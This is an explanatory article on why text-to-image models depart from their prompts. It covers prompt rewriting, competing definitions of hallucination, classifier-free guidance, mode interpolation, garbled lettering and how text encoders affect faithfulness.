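# Deliberate and unwanted departures from the prompt in text-to-image generation, and how faithfulness is evaluated

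## What a prompt leaves open and what counts as a departure

A text-to-image model produces a picture to match a written description, called the prompt. Researchers at the University of Toronto built the first modern one in 2015, and its pictures measured 32 by 32 pixels. By 2022, systems such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion produced pictures close to photographs in quality. Users could then reasonably ask that a picture match their description as well as look convincing.

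People who prompt text-to-image models often don't get exactly what they asked for. A *departure* is any respect in which an image fails to match its prompt or goes beyond it. Many departures are mistakes, but developers build some in deliberately and artists seek out others. In the widest sense, departures are unavoidable, because the model has to fill in details that the prompt leaves open. The prompt "a doctor beside a red bicycle" has six words, while a typical output has about a million pixels, each of which must have some colour.

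### The parts of the system

Many systems use *prompt rewriting*, in which a language model changes or expands the prompt before the image model receives it. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Image generation* gives an example in which the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, which resolves a small ambiguity, but it also makes both animals "cute and friendly" and asks for a "warm, heartwarming style", neither of which the user requested. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes more extensive rewriting in the company's service for DALL-E 3, a model it retired in March 2026. Customers could not switch the rewriting off, and it turned "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" into a paragraph with a setting sun, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier.

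Developers disagree about how much a rewriter should do. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the technical report on an open-source family of image models, says that many rewriters add details that drift from what the user meant. Its rule is that an already clear prompt should pass through essentially unchanged, so that the rewriter translates rather than embellishes. This is a good rule but hard to keep. In the report's own showcase example, the rewriter turns the request "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster" into a navy chalkboard in three sections, with a book, a shopping cart and a launching rocket. The rewriter chose these details, though the user was presumably glad to have them.

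The text encoder then converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its words in context. Developers usually feed the prompt to a language model and take the values from its last layer, as *i1* (2026), an openly published recipe for such models, does by default. The image generator has no other access to the text. *Boogu-Image-0.1* compares the encoder to a sensor because no later stage can recover what the encoder has lost. In one of its examples, adding a single Chinese character meaning "and" to an idiom about a dragon and a phoenix produced a markedly different picture, although the meaning was the same. The Boogu team also tested encoders of 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters while keeping the rest of the system fixed. Scores on GenEval, an automated check of objects, counts, colours and positions, rose from 0.60 to 0.63 and then to 0.65. The models were only partly trained,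 and the team distrusts GenEval as a ranking of strong models, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

Most image generators today are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to existing pictures and teach a neural network to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image, guided by the encoded prompt, and the program removes some of it. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Because the process turns all of the noise into a picture, it has to fill in even the regions the prompt doesn't mention.

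An autoregressive generator works more like a language model. It represents an image as a series of discrete codes, called tokens, and predicts new tokens from the prompt and the tokens already in place. *InfiHall-Bench* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies visual autoregressive generators, which first predict a very coarse version of the whole picture and then successively finer ones. Here too, the model must assign a token to every position.

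Finally, the random seed is a number that fixes the starting noise in a diffusion model, or the random choices among likely tokens in an autoregressive one. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) identifies the seed and the prompt as the main sources of variation between images from a trained diffusion model. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) reports that when Stable Diffusion 2.1 was prompted for four objects of one kind in some setting, each seed tended to place objects in particular positions. In one comparison, 14 of 16 images from seed 50 were correct, compared with 3 from seed 23. The seed can therefore determine whether an image matches its prompt, so one bad picture is poor evidence about a model.

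### A prompt describes a set of images

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, argue that any description of reasonable length must omit a lot of visual information. Some omitted details are "unmarked defaults", which are too normal to mention, such as the fact that a doctor is wearing clothes or that the light has a source. Others are implied by the scene, such as the tool a monkey uses to cut a cake or the ground under a bicycle's wheels. A prompt that only mentions a doctor also leaves open the country, which affects how the doctor dresses, as well as the style, the lens, the camera height and the way the doctor faces.

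A prompt therefore describes a set of acceptable images and not a single image. Suppose that a prompt *P* makes the requirements *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ. Then the acceptable set is

*A*(*P*) = { *I* : the image *I* satisfies *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ }.

The example prompt has four requirements: there is a doctor, there is a bicycle, the bicycle is red, and the doctor and bicycle are side by side. Each of these is an *atom*, the smallest part of a prompt that can be checked separately. *Faithfulness* is agreement between the image and the prompt, and on the simplest account an image is faithful if it belongs to *A*(*P*). But every image in the set also contains many details that the four atoms don't specify, because a doctor in a picture must have some height and a bicycle must point in some direction.

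A system could limit what it adds to a prompt by drawing vaguely, an approach Hutchinson and colleagues call "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out". Ideally the picture would be consistent with all the situations that fit the text, and with no others. A system might blur the background, draw stick figures or turn a person's face away from the viewer. This works only up to a point, because a doctor seen from behind must still be drawn with or without hair, and some ambiguities of language have no visual counterpart. For "a cat chasing a mouse on a skateboard", a drawing can hardly leave open which animal is on the skateboard. Their alternative, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", is to return several images that together cover the possible readings. They think this is more practical, but someone has to choose which kinds of variety to show, such as whether a batch of doctors should vary in age, sex, dress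 or nationality.

### Six results from one prompt

Suppose a user types "a doctor beside a red bicycle" several times, and two of the resulting images fall outside the acceptable set. One shows the doctor without a bicycle, which is an *omission*. The other shows the doctor beside a blue bicycle, which is a *contradiction* because the model drew something the prompt requests but drew it wrongly.

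A third image shows the doctor and the red bicycle with a dog between them. The prompt neither mentions nor implies a dog, so it is an *addition*. The image still satisfies all four atoms. A user who wanted a clean illustration for a leaflet may be annoyed by the dog, but cannot point to any word in the prompt that the image contradicts.

The next result is visible only across several images. The user generates fifty, and the doctor in every one is a man in a white coat. Each image is acceptable by itself, since some doctors look like that, so any objection would be to the repetition. An addition that a model makes repeatedly for the same kind of prompt is a *default*.

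Suppose a user types "a doctor" and the developer's rewriter changes it to "an elderly female doctor" before passing it to the image model. The model follows the rewritten prompt and produces an elderly woman, but the user didn't specify age or gender. This is a *deliberate departure* by the developer. Added text that varies the race or gender of the people in images is called a *diversity instruction*, a practice that became notorious in 2024 through Google's Gemini.

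In the last image, the bicycle is red and stands beside the doctor, as the prompt asked, but it sags over the kerb as if melting. The user is an illustrator who was hoping for something like this and chose an erratic model to get it. This departure is also deliberate, but on the user's part. If she had typed "melting", the same image would have followed the prompt.

*Over-realization* occurs when a model draws something that the prompt mentions but does not ask to see. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) gives the example of an island "shaped like a fat dragon", where the error would be to draw an actual dragon. In an example from *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026), a thirsty schoolgirl only thinks about apple juice, so the juice would be an error if the model drew it.

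### The meanings of "hallucination"

Much of the literature calls departures *hallucinations*, but does not agree on which departures the term covers. In image research the word was at first favourable. Baker and Kanade used it in their work on super-resolution, the task of turning a small, coarse picture into a large, sharp one. In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) enlarged pictures of faces from 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128, using what their program had learned from photographs of other faces. The program restored eyebrows and lips for which the small picture held almost no evidence, and they described the extra pixels as "in effect, hallucinated". In *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them*, Baker and Kanade (2002) used "hallucination" as the name of their own method, whose purpose was to invent detail.

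Opinion in super-resolution has since shifted. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) treats hallucination as a defect, which it defines as losing or altering something in the true high-resolution picture, or adding something that picture does not support. Its tests can be this strict because the true picture is available for comparison. A text prompt has no true picture, and the competing definitions use different substitutes for it.

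Qiao and colleagues define hallucination as any content that contradicts or omits a requirement stated in the prompt. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, instead classify failures to follow the prompt as alignment errors, and reserve "hallucination" for what a model adds because of its own biases. Lim, Choi and Shim (2024), in *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering*, compare the image with facts, including ones the prompt doesn't mention, such as the number of hydrogen atoms in a molecule. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, count any inconsistency with either the input or established world knowledge as hallucination.

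Applied to the doctor and the bicycle, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Result | Qiao and colleagues | Kasaei and Rohban | Lim and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle missing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bicycle blue | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Dog added | No | Yes | No | No |
| Always a man in a white coat | No | Yes | No | No |
| Elderly woman, from the rewriter | No | Depends on which prompt one uses | No | No |
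| Melting bicycle, which the user wanted | No | Yes | Yes, if taken literally | Yes |

The columns for Qiao and colleagues and for Kasaei and Rohban have no "yes" in the same row. So two papers could correctly report hallucination rates for the same model without counting any of the same departures.

The elderly woman is an awkward case for Kasaei and Rohban because her age and sex are additions to what the user typed but requirements of the prompt that the image model received. Given that second prompt, a young man would have been the error. Some researchers specify which prompt counts. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) tells the rewriter that its text will be used to generate the image, but that an evaluator will judge the image against the original prompt. This is surely the right choice if the concern is what users get, though it means that the rewriter, rather than the image model,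 may be to blame for a departure.

The melting bicycle shows the limits of a factual standard. Lim and colleagues did not mean theirs for such pictures, since their benchmark, I-HallA, takes its prompts from science and history textbooks, where an invented atom does real harm. *Factuality*, agreement between the image and the real world, differs from faithfulness. A blue bicycle is factual even when the prompt asks for a red one, and a red bicycle with no chain, standing beside a doctor, satisfies every word of the prompt although it could not be ridden.

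Chen and colleagues treat the two as separate subtypes, "faithfulness hallucination" and "factuality hallucination". This distinction is the most useful part of their scheme, though the border is not always clear. They class an X-ray that shows an abdomen instead of the expected chest as an error of domain knowledge, but it looks just as much like a failure to follow the prompt. A bigger problem is that the definition counts a violation of either standard as a hallucination. If a user asks for a bicycle with square wheels, round wheels contradict the prompt and square ones contradict common knowledge about bicycles, so both images count as hallucinations. The definition needs a further rule that the prompt prevails when it conflicts with world knowledge. Even then, it does not cover the dog or the white coat, because adding a dog doesn't contradict a prompt that doesn't mention dogs.

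Hallucination also has a statistical definition that does not involve the prompt. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) uses the word only for images that lie entirely outside the range of the real data. By this definition, a blue bicycle would not be a hallucination even if the user had asked for a red one.

### How wide is an addition?

Only Kasaei and Rohban set out to count the dog and the white coat, and they do it with a formal taxonomy:

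- *Object hallucination*: the prompt specifies a set of objects *O*, and the image contains a non-empty set *O′* with *O′* ∩ *O* = ∅. Their example is a bowl of apples that also holds oranges.
- *Attribute hallucination*: the prompt contains an object with no explicit attributes, and the image gives it an attribute *a′* that the prompt does not imply. A doctor who comes out as a man in a white coat is their own example.
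- *Relation hallucination*: the prompt contains two objects with no explicit relation, and the image shows a relation *r* that the prompt does not entail. A man and a dog become a man walking a dog on a leash.

Read literally, the definition of object hallucination covers almost everything. In the example, *O* = {doctor, bicycle}, so the pavement, the sky, the doctor's shoes and, strictly, even the bicycle's wheels would count as hallucinations. The definitions for attributes and relations make an exception for what the prompt implies, but the one for objects does not. Even with that exception, any definite height or hair colour would count as an attribute hallucination. The definitions are also too narrow in places. The prompt gives the bicycle's colour, which is an explicit attribute, so the attribute definition does not apply to the bicycle, and the model could make it rusty or gold-rimmed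 without hallucinating. Likewise, the prompt already states a relation, "beside", so the relation definition does not cover a doctor who is repairing the bicycle. These are probably drafting errors in a very short position paper, and asking whether the prompt settles the *kind* of attribute or relation in question could fix them.

The excessive breadth is harder to fix. One could exempt whatever the prompt implies, as the word *addition* does here. That exempts the pavement and the wheels, but implication comes in degrees. If "doctor" implies a stethoscope, it is hard to say why it doesn't also imply a white coat. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that a system risks repeating social stereotypes when it fills in implied details, so the exemption is least reliable for stereotyped details, where it matters most.

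Super-resolution research offers another test. *Hallucination Score* (2025) counts new detail only to the extent that a viewer would recognise it as anomalous, and ignores texture nobody would notice. The sky is harmless by this test. But the test also misses the white coat, which nobody finds anomalous, even though Kasaei and Rohban wrote their paper largely because of such details.

Their examples suggest a better repair than either, which is to count patterns across many images. They write that a doctor may "consistently" appear as a man and that a wedding cake may "always" be tall, tiered and white, and they grant that some of these associations are not errors in themselves. Their concern is the default, which is a pattern across many images, but their formulas test one image at a time. If one counts patterns, fifty male doctors out of fifty matter, but the sky over one particular bicycle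 no longer does. The drawback is that no single image can then be a hallucination of this kind. It also becomes hard to accept their description of hallucination as an "upper bound" on what a model should draw, next to the "lower bound" of what the user requested, if the upper bound means no additions at all, because no image could meet it.

### Who wanted it

None of these definitions can be used to tell whether a departure is deliberate, because that depends on what somebody wanted, which the image doesn't show. An image with the elderly woman whom the rewriter added might be identical in every pixel to one where she appeared because of the random seed. Similarly, the melting bicycle is a success for the illustrator but a fault for someone who needs a picture for a repair manual.

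To find out whether a departure was deliberate or unwanted, one needs the prompt as the user typed it, the prompt as the image model received it, the developer's instructions to the language model that rewrites prompts, or the user's own account. OpenAI returns the revised prompt to developers along with the image, and Microsoft did the same for DALL-E 3. A revised prompt shows that the wording changed before the image model received it, so the image model did not cause that change, but it does not show why the wording changed. The "cute and friendly" otter may reflect an instruction from the developer or a tendency of the language model, and the only reason OpenAI's page gives for the revision is improved performance. The developer and the user may also disagree. A developer may have wanted the elderly woman in the picture when the user had a particular young man in mind, in which case the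 departure was deliberate but the user did not want it.

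## Theories of why an image generator adds, drops and blends content

When no one has rewritten the prompt, a departure from it must come from the image model, its sampling method, or the images and captions it was trained on. Researchers have worked out several such causes in settings simple enough to calculate exactly. These theories mostly do not compete, because they explain different departures.

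### What captions leave out

An image model learns from pictures paired with captions, and people seldom write a caption to record everything a picture shows. *Concadia* (2021), a study of images on Wikipedia, distinguishes descriptions, which are meant to replace an image, from captions, which add context to it. Much training text does neither well. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) notes that the captions in LAION, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, come from the alternative text in web pages. For a portrait, that text may name the sitter and the photographer without mentioning clothes, position or background. People who caption images systematically leave out certain types of information, which *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) calls *reporting bias*.

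Training pushes the model towards *p*(*x*|*c*), the distribution of training pictures *x* that accompany a caption *c*. If the training set has 100 photographs of doctors, 80 of them in white coats, and every caption just reads "doctor", a model that has learned *p*(*x*|*c*) perfectly will draw a white coat 80 percent of the time when given the prompt "doctor", even though the prompt doesn't mention one.

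Adding the coats is not an error under the training objective. The objective is the squared error of the network's noise estimates, which has two parts. One comes from the gap between the network's estimate and the best possible estimate, and no network can reduce the other. The best possible estimate is an average over all the training pictures that fit the caption and the noisy image, including those with coats. A model that gave coats to only half of its doctors would therefore have a higher error than one that gave them to 80 percent, as in the training pictures.

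The figure of 80 percent depends on how often the doctors wear coats and how often the caption writers mention them. If the writers had mentioned every coat, the bare caption "doctor" would accompany only the 20 photographs without one, and a perfect model would never add a coat to that prompt. If they had mentioned half of the coats, 40 of the 60 photographs captioned "doctor" would show one, or 67 percent. So the strongest defaults should be common features that caption writers leave out. Developers now reduce these omissions with long machine-written captions, and those used for *Lens* (2026) are supposed to be detailed enough to reconstruct the image.

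An image generator can fail to follow a prompt about something visible in its training pictures if the captions didn't mention it. In one experiment in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers trained models on pictures of two objects that varied in colour and shape, with captions that named fewer and fewer of these four factors. The models accurately drew the factors that their training captions had named, but got the others right at a rate close to chance.

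Captions seldom mention absent things. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) suggests that this is partly why models handle negative references badly. If the word "dog" nearly always accompanies a picture of a dog, training does little to teach a model to treat "no dog" differently, which may account for some over-realization.

A related problem arises when two attributes nearly always occur together in the training data. *CoInD* (2025) found that conditional diffusion models carry over such dependencies instead of combining attributes independently. If a combination never occurs in the data, the model has no examples from which to learn *p*(*x*|*c*), and the objective does not determine what it should draw.

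### Guidance

The caption gap alone can't easily explain white coats in fifty pictures out of fifty. If each picture has an 80 percent chance of showing one, the chance that all fifty do is about 1 in 70,000. But most text-to-image systems do not sample from *p*(*x*|*c*) as they learned it. They use *guidance*, a sampling setting that pushes an image harder towards its prompt but reduces variety.

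Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual method. During training, the developer randomly blanks out some of the captions, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with a prompt and without. Up to a scale factor, each noise estimate gives a *score*, the direction in which a small change to the noisy picture would raise its probability fastest. Let *s*(*x*, *c*) be the score with the prompt and *s*(*x*) the score without it. At each step the sampler uses

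*ŝ*(*x*, *c*) = *s*(*x*) + *w* [ *s*(*x*, *c*) − *s*(*x*) ].

With *w* = 0 the sampler ignores the prompt, and with *w* = 1 it runs the ordinary prompted model without guidance. Above 1, it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. *GuidanceNFT* (2026) and much recent work use this convention, while Ho and Salimans' *w* is smaller by one. Typical settings are well above 1. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists defaults of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2.

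If one treats the guided score as the score of a single distribution, that distribution is

*p*_w(*x*|*c*) ∝ *p*(*x*|*c*)ʷ *p*(*x*)¹⁻ʷ = *p*(*x*|*c*) · [ *p*(*x*|*c*) / *p*(*x*) ]ʷ⁻¹.

In the second form, guidance takes the factor by which the prompt makes each picture more likely, raises it to a power, and multiplies the picture's probability by the result.

Suppose there are only two possible pictures, one with a white coat and one without. The coat has a probability of 0.1 overall and 0.8 given "doctor". The prompt therefore multiplies the probability of the coat by 8 (0.8/0.1) and that of the other picture by about 0.22 (0.2/0.9), so each extra unit of *w* multiplies the odds of a coat by 36. At *w* = 3, the weights are 0.8³ × 0.1⁻² = 51.2 for the coat and 0.2³ × 0.9⁻² ≈ 0.0099 for no coat. The probability of a coat is then 51.2/51.2099 ≈ 0.9998.

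| *w* | Odds of a coat | Probability of a coat | Chance that fifty doctors in a row wear one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 144 to 1 | 0.993 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 5,184 to 1 | 0.9998 | 0.99 |

Requested content benefits in the same way. If 60 percent of images for "red bicycle" contain a red bicycle at *w* = 1, compared with 1 in 1,000 images made without a prompt, then at *w* = 3 only about one image in 3.4 million lacks one. Developers accept the loss of variety because unguided images are often incoherent and unfaithful, even from large models. But the formula strengthens whatever the prompt makes more likely, whether or not the user asked for it, so the setting that improves faithfulness also makes the model's defaults more common.

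Real samplers do not draw exactly from the idealised distribution, so these figures are not forecasts of their output. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved this by counterexample in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*. The sampler combines two noisy distributions at every step, which is not the same as combining the clean distributions and then adding noise. In one of their examples, all images form a bell curve with variance 2, and the prompted ones form another with the same centre and variance 1. At *w* = 3 the idealised distribution has variance 0.5, but DDPM, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, gives 0.39, and the deterministic sampler DDIM gives 0.25, so the formula understates the loss of variety, at least in this case.

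The idealised formula still makes the testable prediction that guidance should amplify whatever is more common with the prompt than without it, whether or not it is the majority. Suppose that, without guidance, 55 percent of the people a model draws for some occupation are women, compared with 62 percent when it has no prompt. Because the prompt slightly lowers the share of women, guidance at *w* = 3 would lower it further, to 41 percent.

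Kim and colleagues found this pattern in two real models. They compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations and four wordings of the prompt. The break-even point, at which stronger guidance neither raised nor lowered the share of women, was about 61 percent on Stable Diffusion 3 and 63 percent on FLUX.2. Occupations with a modest majority of women therefore tended to lose some of them. On FLUX.2, guidance amplified the real-world majority in 96 percent of cases for mostly male occupations, but in only 40 percent for mostly female ones. The team attributed this to a surplus of women in the images that the models produce without a prompt. When they shifted the empty prompt towards "male", the break-even points moved to 52 and 50 percent. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the team altered only the term that is supposed to cause the pattern, although the exact percentages are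 open to doubt because an automatic classifier assigned the genders.

If a dog is as likely to face left as right, both with the prompt and without it, the idealised formula keeps the split even. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derive a pull towards one side that the formula misses. They represent the unprompted distribution as one broad bell curve and the prompted one as several clusters, on the grounds that unprompted images from real models are much poorer. They solve for the guided distribution exactly in this setting and find that guidance exaggerates each cluster's distinctive features and concentrates samples around a prototype, the picture the sampler would reach if it started from zero noise.

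To test this, they chose prompts whose images split almost evenly, for example by the direction a subject faces or the colour of a flower, and generated images with FLUX-Klein-9B from 512 starting noises. The share that matched the prototype grew with guidance. Some variety remained even at high guidance, as their solution predicts, because the factor that concentrates the samples never becomes narrower than one of the original clusters, however large *w* is. The solution assumes that all clusters have the same shape and lie equally far from the centre, but there is no reason to expect this of real images.

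The effect of guidance also depends on its timing. According to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), guidance in the early steps suppresses the weaker clusters, such as images of doctors without coats, and guidance in the late steps reduces variety within each cluster. The paper proposes guiding mainly in the middle steps.

Very strong guidance may also produce images unlike any in the data. Chidambaram and colleagues showed in 2024, for simple one-dimensional cases, that strong guidance drives samples to the edge of the prompted distribution, where a small error in the score can push them outside it. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) shows that with many classes in many dimensions, samples crowd at the edge only for classes on the surface of the whole arrangement of classes.

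### Blends between clusters

A diffusion model can produce such impossible images even without guidance or a prompt. Sumukh Aithal and three colleagues, in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, traced some of them to the shape of the score function. A *mode* is a cluster of similar data, and in *mode interpolation* the model generates samples that lie between two clusters and belong to neither.

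Two clusters on a line are enough to show the problem. Put them at −1 and +1, with equal weight and spread σ. The true score is

*s*(*x*) = [ tanh(*x*/σ²) − *x* ] / σ².

The score pushes a sample left of the midpoint towards the left cluster and a sample right of it towards the right cluster. Its slope at the midpoint is (1/σ² − 1)/σ², which is 12 when σ = 0.5 and 9,900 when σ = 0.1. The effective spread σ shrinks as the sampler removes noise, so the true score becomes almost a sudden jump at the midpoint. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, which replace the jump with a more gradual change. A sample in this region gets only a weak push to either side, and sampling may end before it reaches a cluster.

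Aithal and colleagues began with bell curves on a line, and the model generated samples in the gaps between neighbouring clusters. They attributed this to the model smoothing the score too much in the gaps, and found fewer such samples when the clusters were further apart. On a two-dimensional grid of clusters, these samples again fell between nearest neighbours. They then trained a model on simple pictures of triangles, squares and pentagons in which no shape appeared twice, and some of its pictures repeated a shape. A model trained on photographs of hands produced hands with the wrong number of fingers.

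They also proposed detecting such samples by measuring the variance of the network's guess at the finished picture over a stretch of late steps. The noise estimate at each step implies this guess, which settles towards the end for a normal sample but keeps changing for a stray one.

How useful such a test is depends on how rare the stray outputs are. Suppose it caught 80 percent of malformed hands and kept 80 percent of sound ones. If one hand in ten were malformed, it would flag 8 bad hands and 18 good ones out of every hundred. It would still take little compute as a first filter, since it requires no second model.

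Later work mostly accepts smoothing as a cause and tries to reduce it. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) sharpens the score during sampling. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, first made the problem worse on purpose. With three clusters on a line, they smoothed the score further, either by penalising large network weights or by using less training data, and both changes produced more strays. They also derived a lower bound on the probability density that a model assigns to a point at distance δ from the data:

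*p*(*x*) ≥ *C* exp( −*S*δ − *L*δ²/2 ).

Here *C* is the lowest density at the edge of the data, *S* limits the size of the score and *L* limits how quickly the score changes. A smooth score has a small *L*, which raises the bound. The bound proves that some probability must fall outside the data, but not that a sharper score reduces the amount, because the actual amount can stay the same when the minimum falls.

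The experiments support that claim better. Penalizing smoothness during training cut hallucinations by up to about a quarter. For hands, however, errors in the score accounted for less than half of the variation in hallucinations (*R*² = 0.44), so other causes may also contribute.

The choice of sampler may be one reason image generators hallucinate. In *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a mixture of bell curves, DDIM can get stuck on the line between the two nearest clusters after a critical time. DDPM adds fresh noise that helps samples leave that region, and in their experiments, samples that entered the region became hallucinations significantly less often with DDPM than with DDIM. Adding some random steps to DDIM also helped.

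Mode interpolation explains little about faithfulness to the prompt. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) treats it as independent of the text condition, and adds that not every interpolation is a hallucination, since people sometimes want a blend that the training data lacks.

### Garbled lettering

Interpolation less naturally explains signs on which every letter is sharp but the words are nonsense. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes these to *local generation bias*, a network's tendency to denoise each region mainly from that region's own contents, so the letters come out as if the model had drawn each one separately.

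The first experiment used pictures of 8 or 16 parentheses, always with an even number of left ones and an even number of right ones. The model soon drew clear parentheses, but about half of its pictures broke the rule, as would happen if each symbol were random. With 8 symbols, it eventually memorised its training pictures, yet a quarter of its output was still wrong. With 16, its error rate stayed at chance until the end of training.

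The second experiment used pictures of four handwritten digits, with the top two adding up to the same number as the bottom two. There are 670 such combinations, and the team held back 200 of them from training. The sums matched in about 90 percent of the pictures generated by a transformer and about 21 percent of those generated by a U-Net, an older type of network. But fewer than 0.5 percent of their pictures showed a valid combination from outside the training set, so neither network had learned to add in any useful sense.

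Lu and colleagues measured the bias by calculating how strongly the output in one region depends on each part of the input. Their *local dependency ratio* is the share of that dependence, measured in squared gradients, that comes from the region itself. A ratio of 1 means the rest of the picture has no influence. The U-Net's ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training, while the transformer's started high and fell at about the same time as its accuracy rose.

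Both types of network have an architecture that can combine information from the whole image. The parity rule is still hard for them to learn because any two parentheses are statistically independent, and the rule appears only across the whole row. Lu and colleagues proved that, under this condition, a two-layer network with small starting weights moves early in training towards a state in which each output depends only on its own position. In that state, the gradient does not push the network towards using other positions.

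Real spelling is easier to get right, because neighbouring letters help predict each other. The team still found a similar sequence when they trained models on 1,000 common English words and 1,000 Chinese characters. The models produced fuzzy shapes, then well-formed nonsense, then memorised examples. The team also measured high ratios in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 on images with text. This agrees with the theory but is weaker evidence, since a high ratio shows that a network works locally, not that working locally caused any particular misspelling.

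### From toy settings to working models

Each of these theories identifies a cause that is sufficient in a simplified setting, but none establishes how often that cause operates in current commercial models, where several causes can produce the same picture. The white coat may come from the training data, from guidance or from both, and mode interpolation and local generation bias explain a sixth finger about equally well. Experiments on attention and text encoders are more informative about missing objects than any of these theories. The caption gap affects any generator that learns from captions, and developers also use guidance outside diffusion models, but the results on interpolation and local generation concern only diffusion models.

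Separating the causes requires changing one part of a system while keeping the rest fixed, as Kim and colleagues did with the empty prompt. Outsiders can do this with an open model, though they can still misjudge the amount of guidance from the sampler's setting. *GuidanceNFT* describes a training method called Model Guidance, which builds guidance into the network with an effective strength of 1/(1 − λ), where the developer chooses λ. With λ = 2/3, the pictures have guidance equivalent to *w* = 3 even though the sampler applies none.

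*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) studies images that recur when a system receives unknown or ambiguous input, including one the researchers call "Lady-Birdhead". Each version of the model had its own set of these images. This pattern is roughly what one would expect when a prompt resembles no training caption, leaving no data from which to learn *p*(*x*|*c*). But as is often the case for outsiders studying a closed model, the researchers had only prompts and images, without access to the model or its training data. They could say only that they believed gaps in the data were the likely cause.

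## Experiments on where departures arise in generation and training

Researchers who have a model's weights can test such explanations directly. They can swap the text encoder, overwrite internal values during generation, or retrain the model, then check whether a departure becomes more or less common.

### The text encoder

Early versions of Stable Diffusion used the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to pick out each image's caption from a batch of captions. A batch rarely contains both "a red bicycle and a blue car" and "a blue bicycle and a red car", so CLIP could usually find the right caption by using which words occurred and ignoring their order. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the resulting encoders as treating a prompt like a "bag of words". Models trained to write captions must produce the words in order, and they do much better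 on tests of word order and of which attribute belongs to which object.

*Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023) tested how much of a prompt survives encoding by having a second program reconstruct the prompt from the encoder's output alone. The reconstructions scored 33.3 for a small CLIP encoder and 46.0 for a larger one on BLEU-4, a measure of overlapping word sequences on which 100 is a perfect match. All the encoders did poorly at preserving which attributes belonged to which objects, even when the reconstruction contained the right words. The best encoder had been trained with shuffled captions as wrong answers, which supports the explanation based on the training task. However, the program worked from a single summary vector, while Stable Diffusion receives a separate vector for every token, so the image generator has more information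 than the program did.

CLIP's text vectors do not cleanly separate the words of a prompt. Each word's vector can include information only from that word and the words before it, and training acts directly only on the vector of a marker that ends the text. *Magnet* (2024) encoded prompts with and without a colour word, then swapped some of the vectors between the two versions. Swapping those of the end marker and the padding after it significantly affected the colour in the picture, so an object's colour does not depend only on the word for that object. In *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing*, Mun, Nam and colleagues (2025) attribute edits that spill over onto the wrong object to the end marker.

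T5, an encoder that Google trained on text alone, makes fewer of these mistakes. *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) examined both encoders as they processed prompts such as "a green bench and a red car", and counted an error when "car" drew more on "green" than on "red". CLIP had more errors than T5. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper on Google's Imagen, also compared an image model trained with T5 to one trained with CLIP. Human raters preferred the T5 model's agreement with the prompt in all 11 categories of the DrawBench test set. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training task, because the T5 encoder has about 4.7 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as a large CLIP text encoder.

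Newer language models are not always better encoders. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their last-layer output gave worse results than T5. In the *i1* comparison, T5Gemma, a recent successor to T5, outperformed ordinary language models and a modern CLIP-type encoder. But the best combination of encoders included the CLIP-type one, so it must supply something the others lack.

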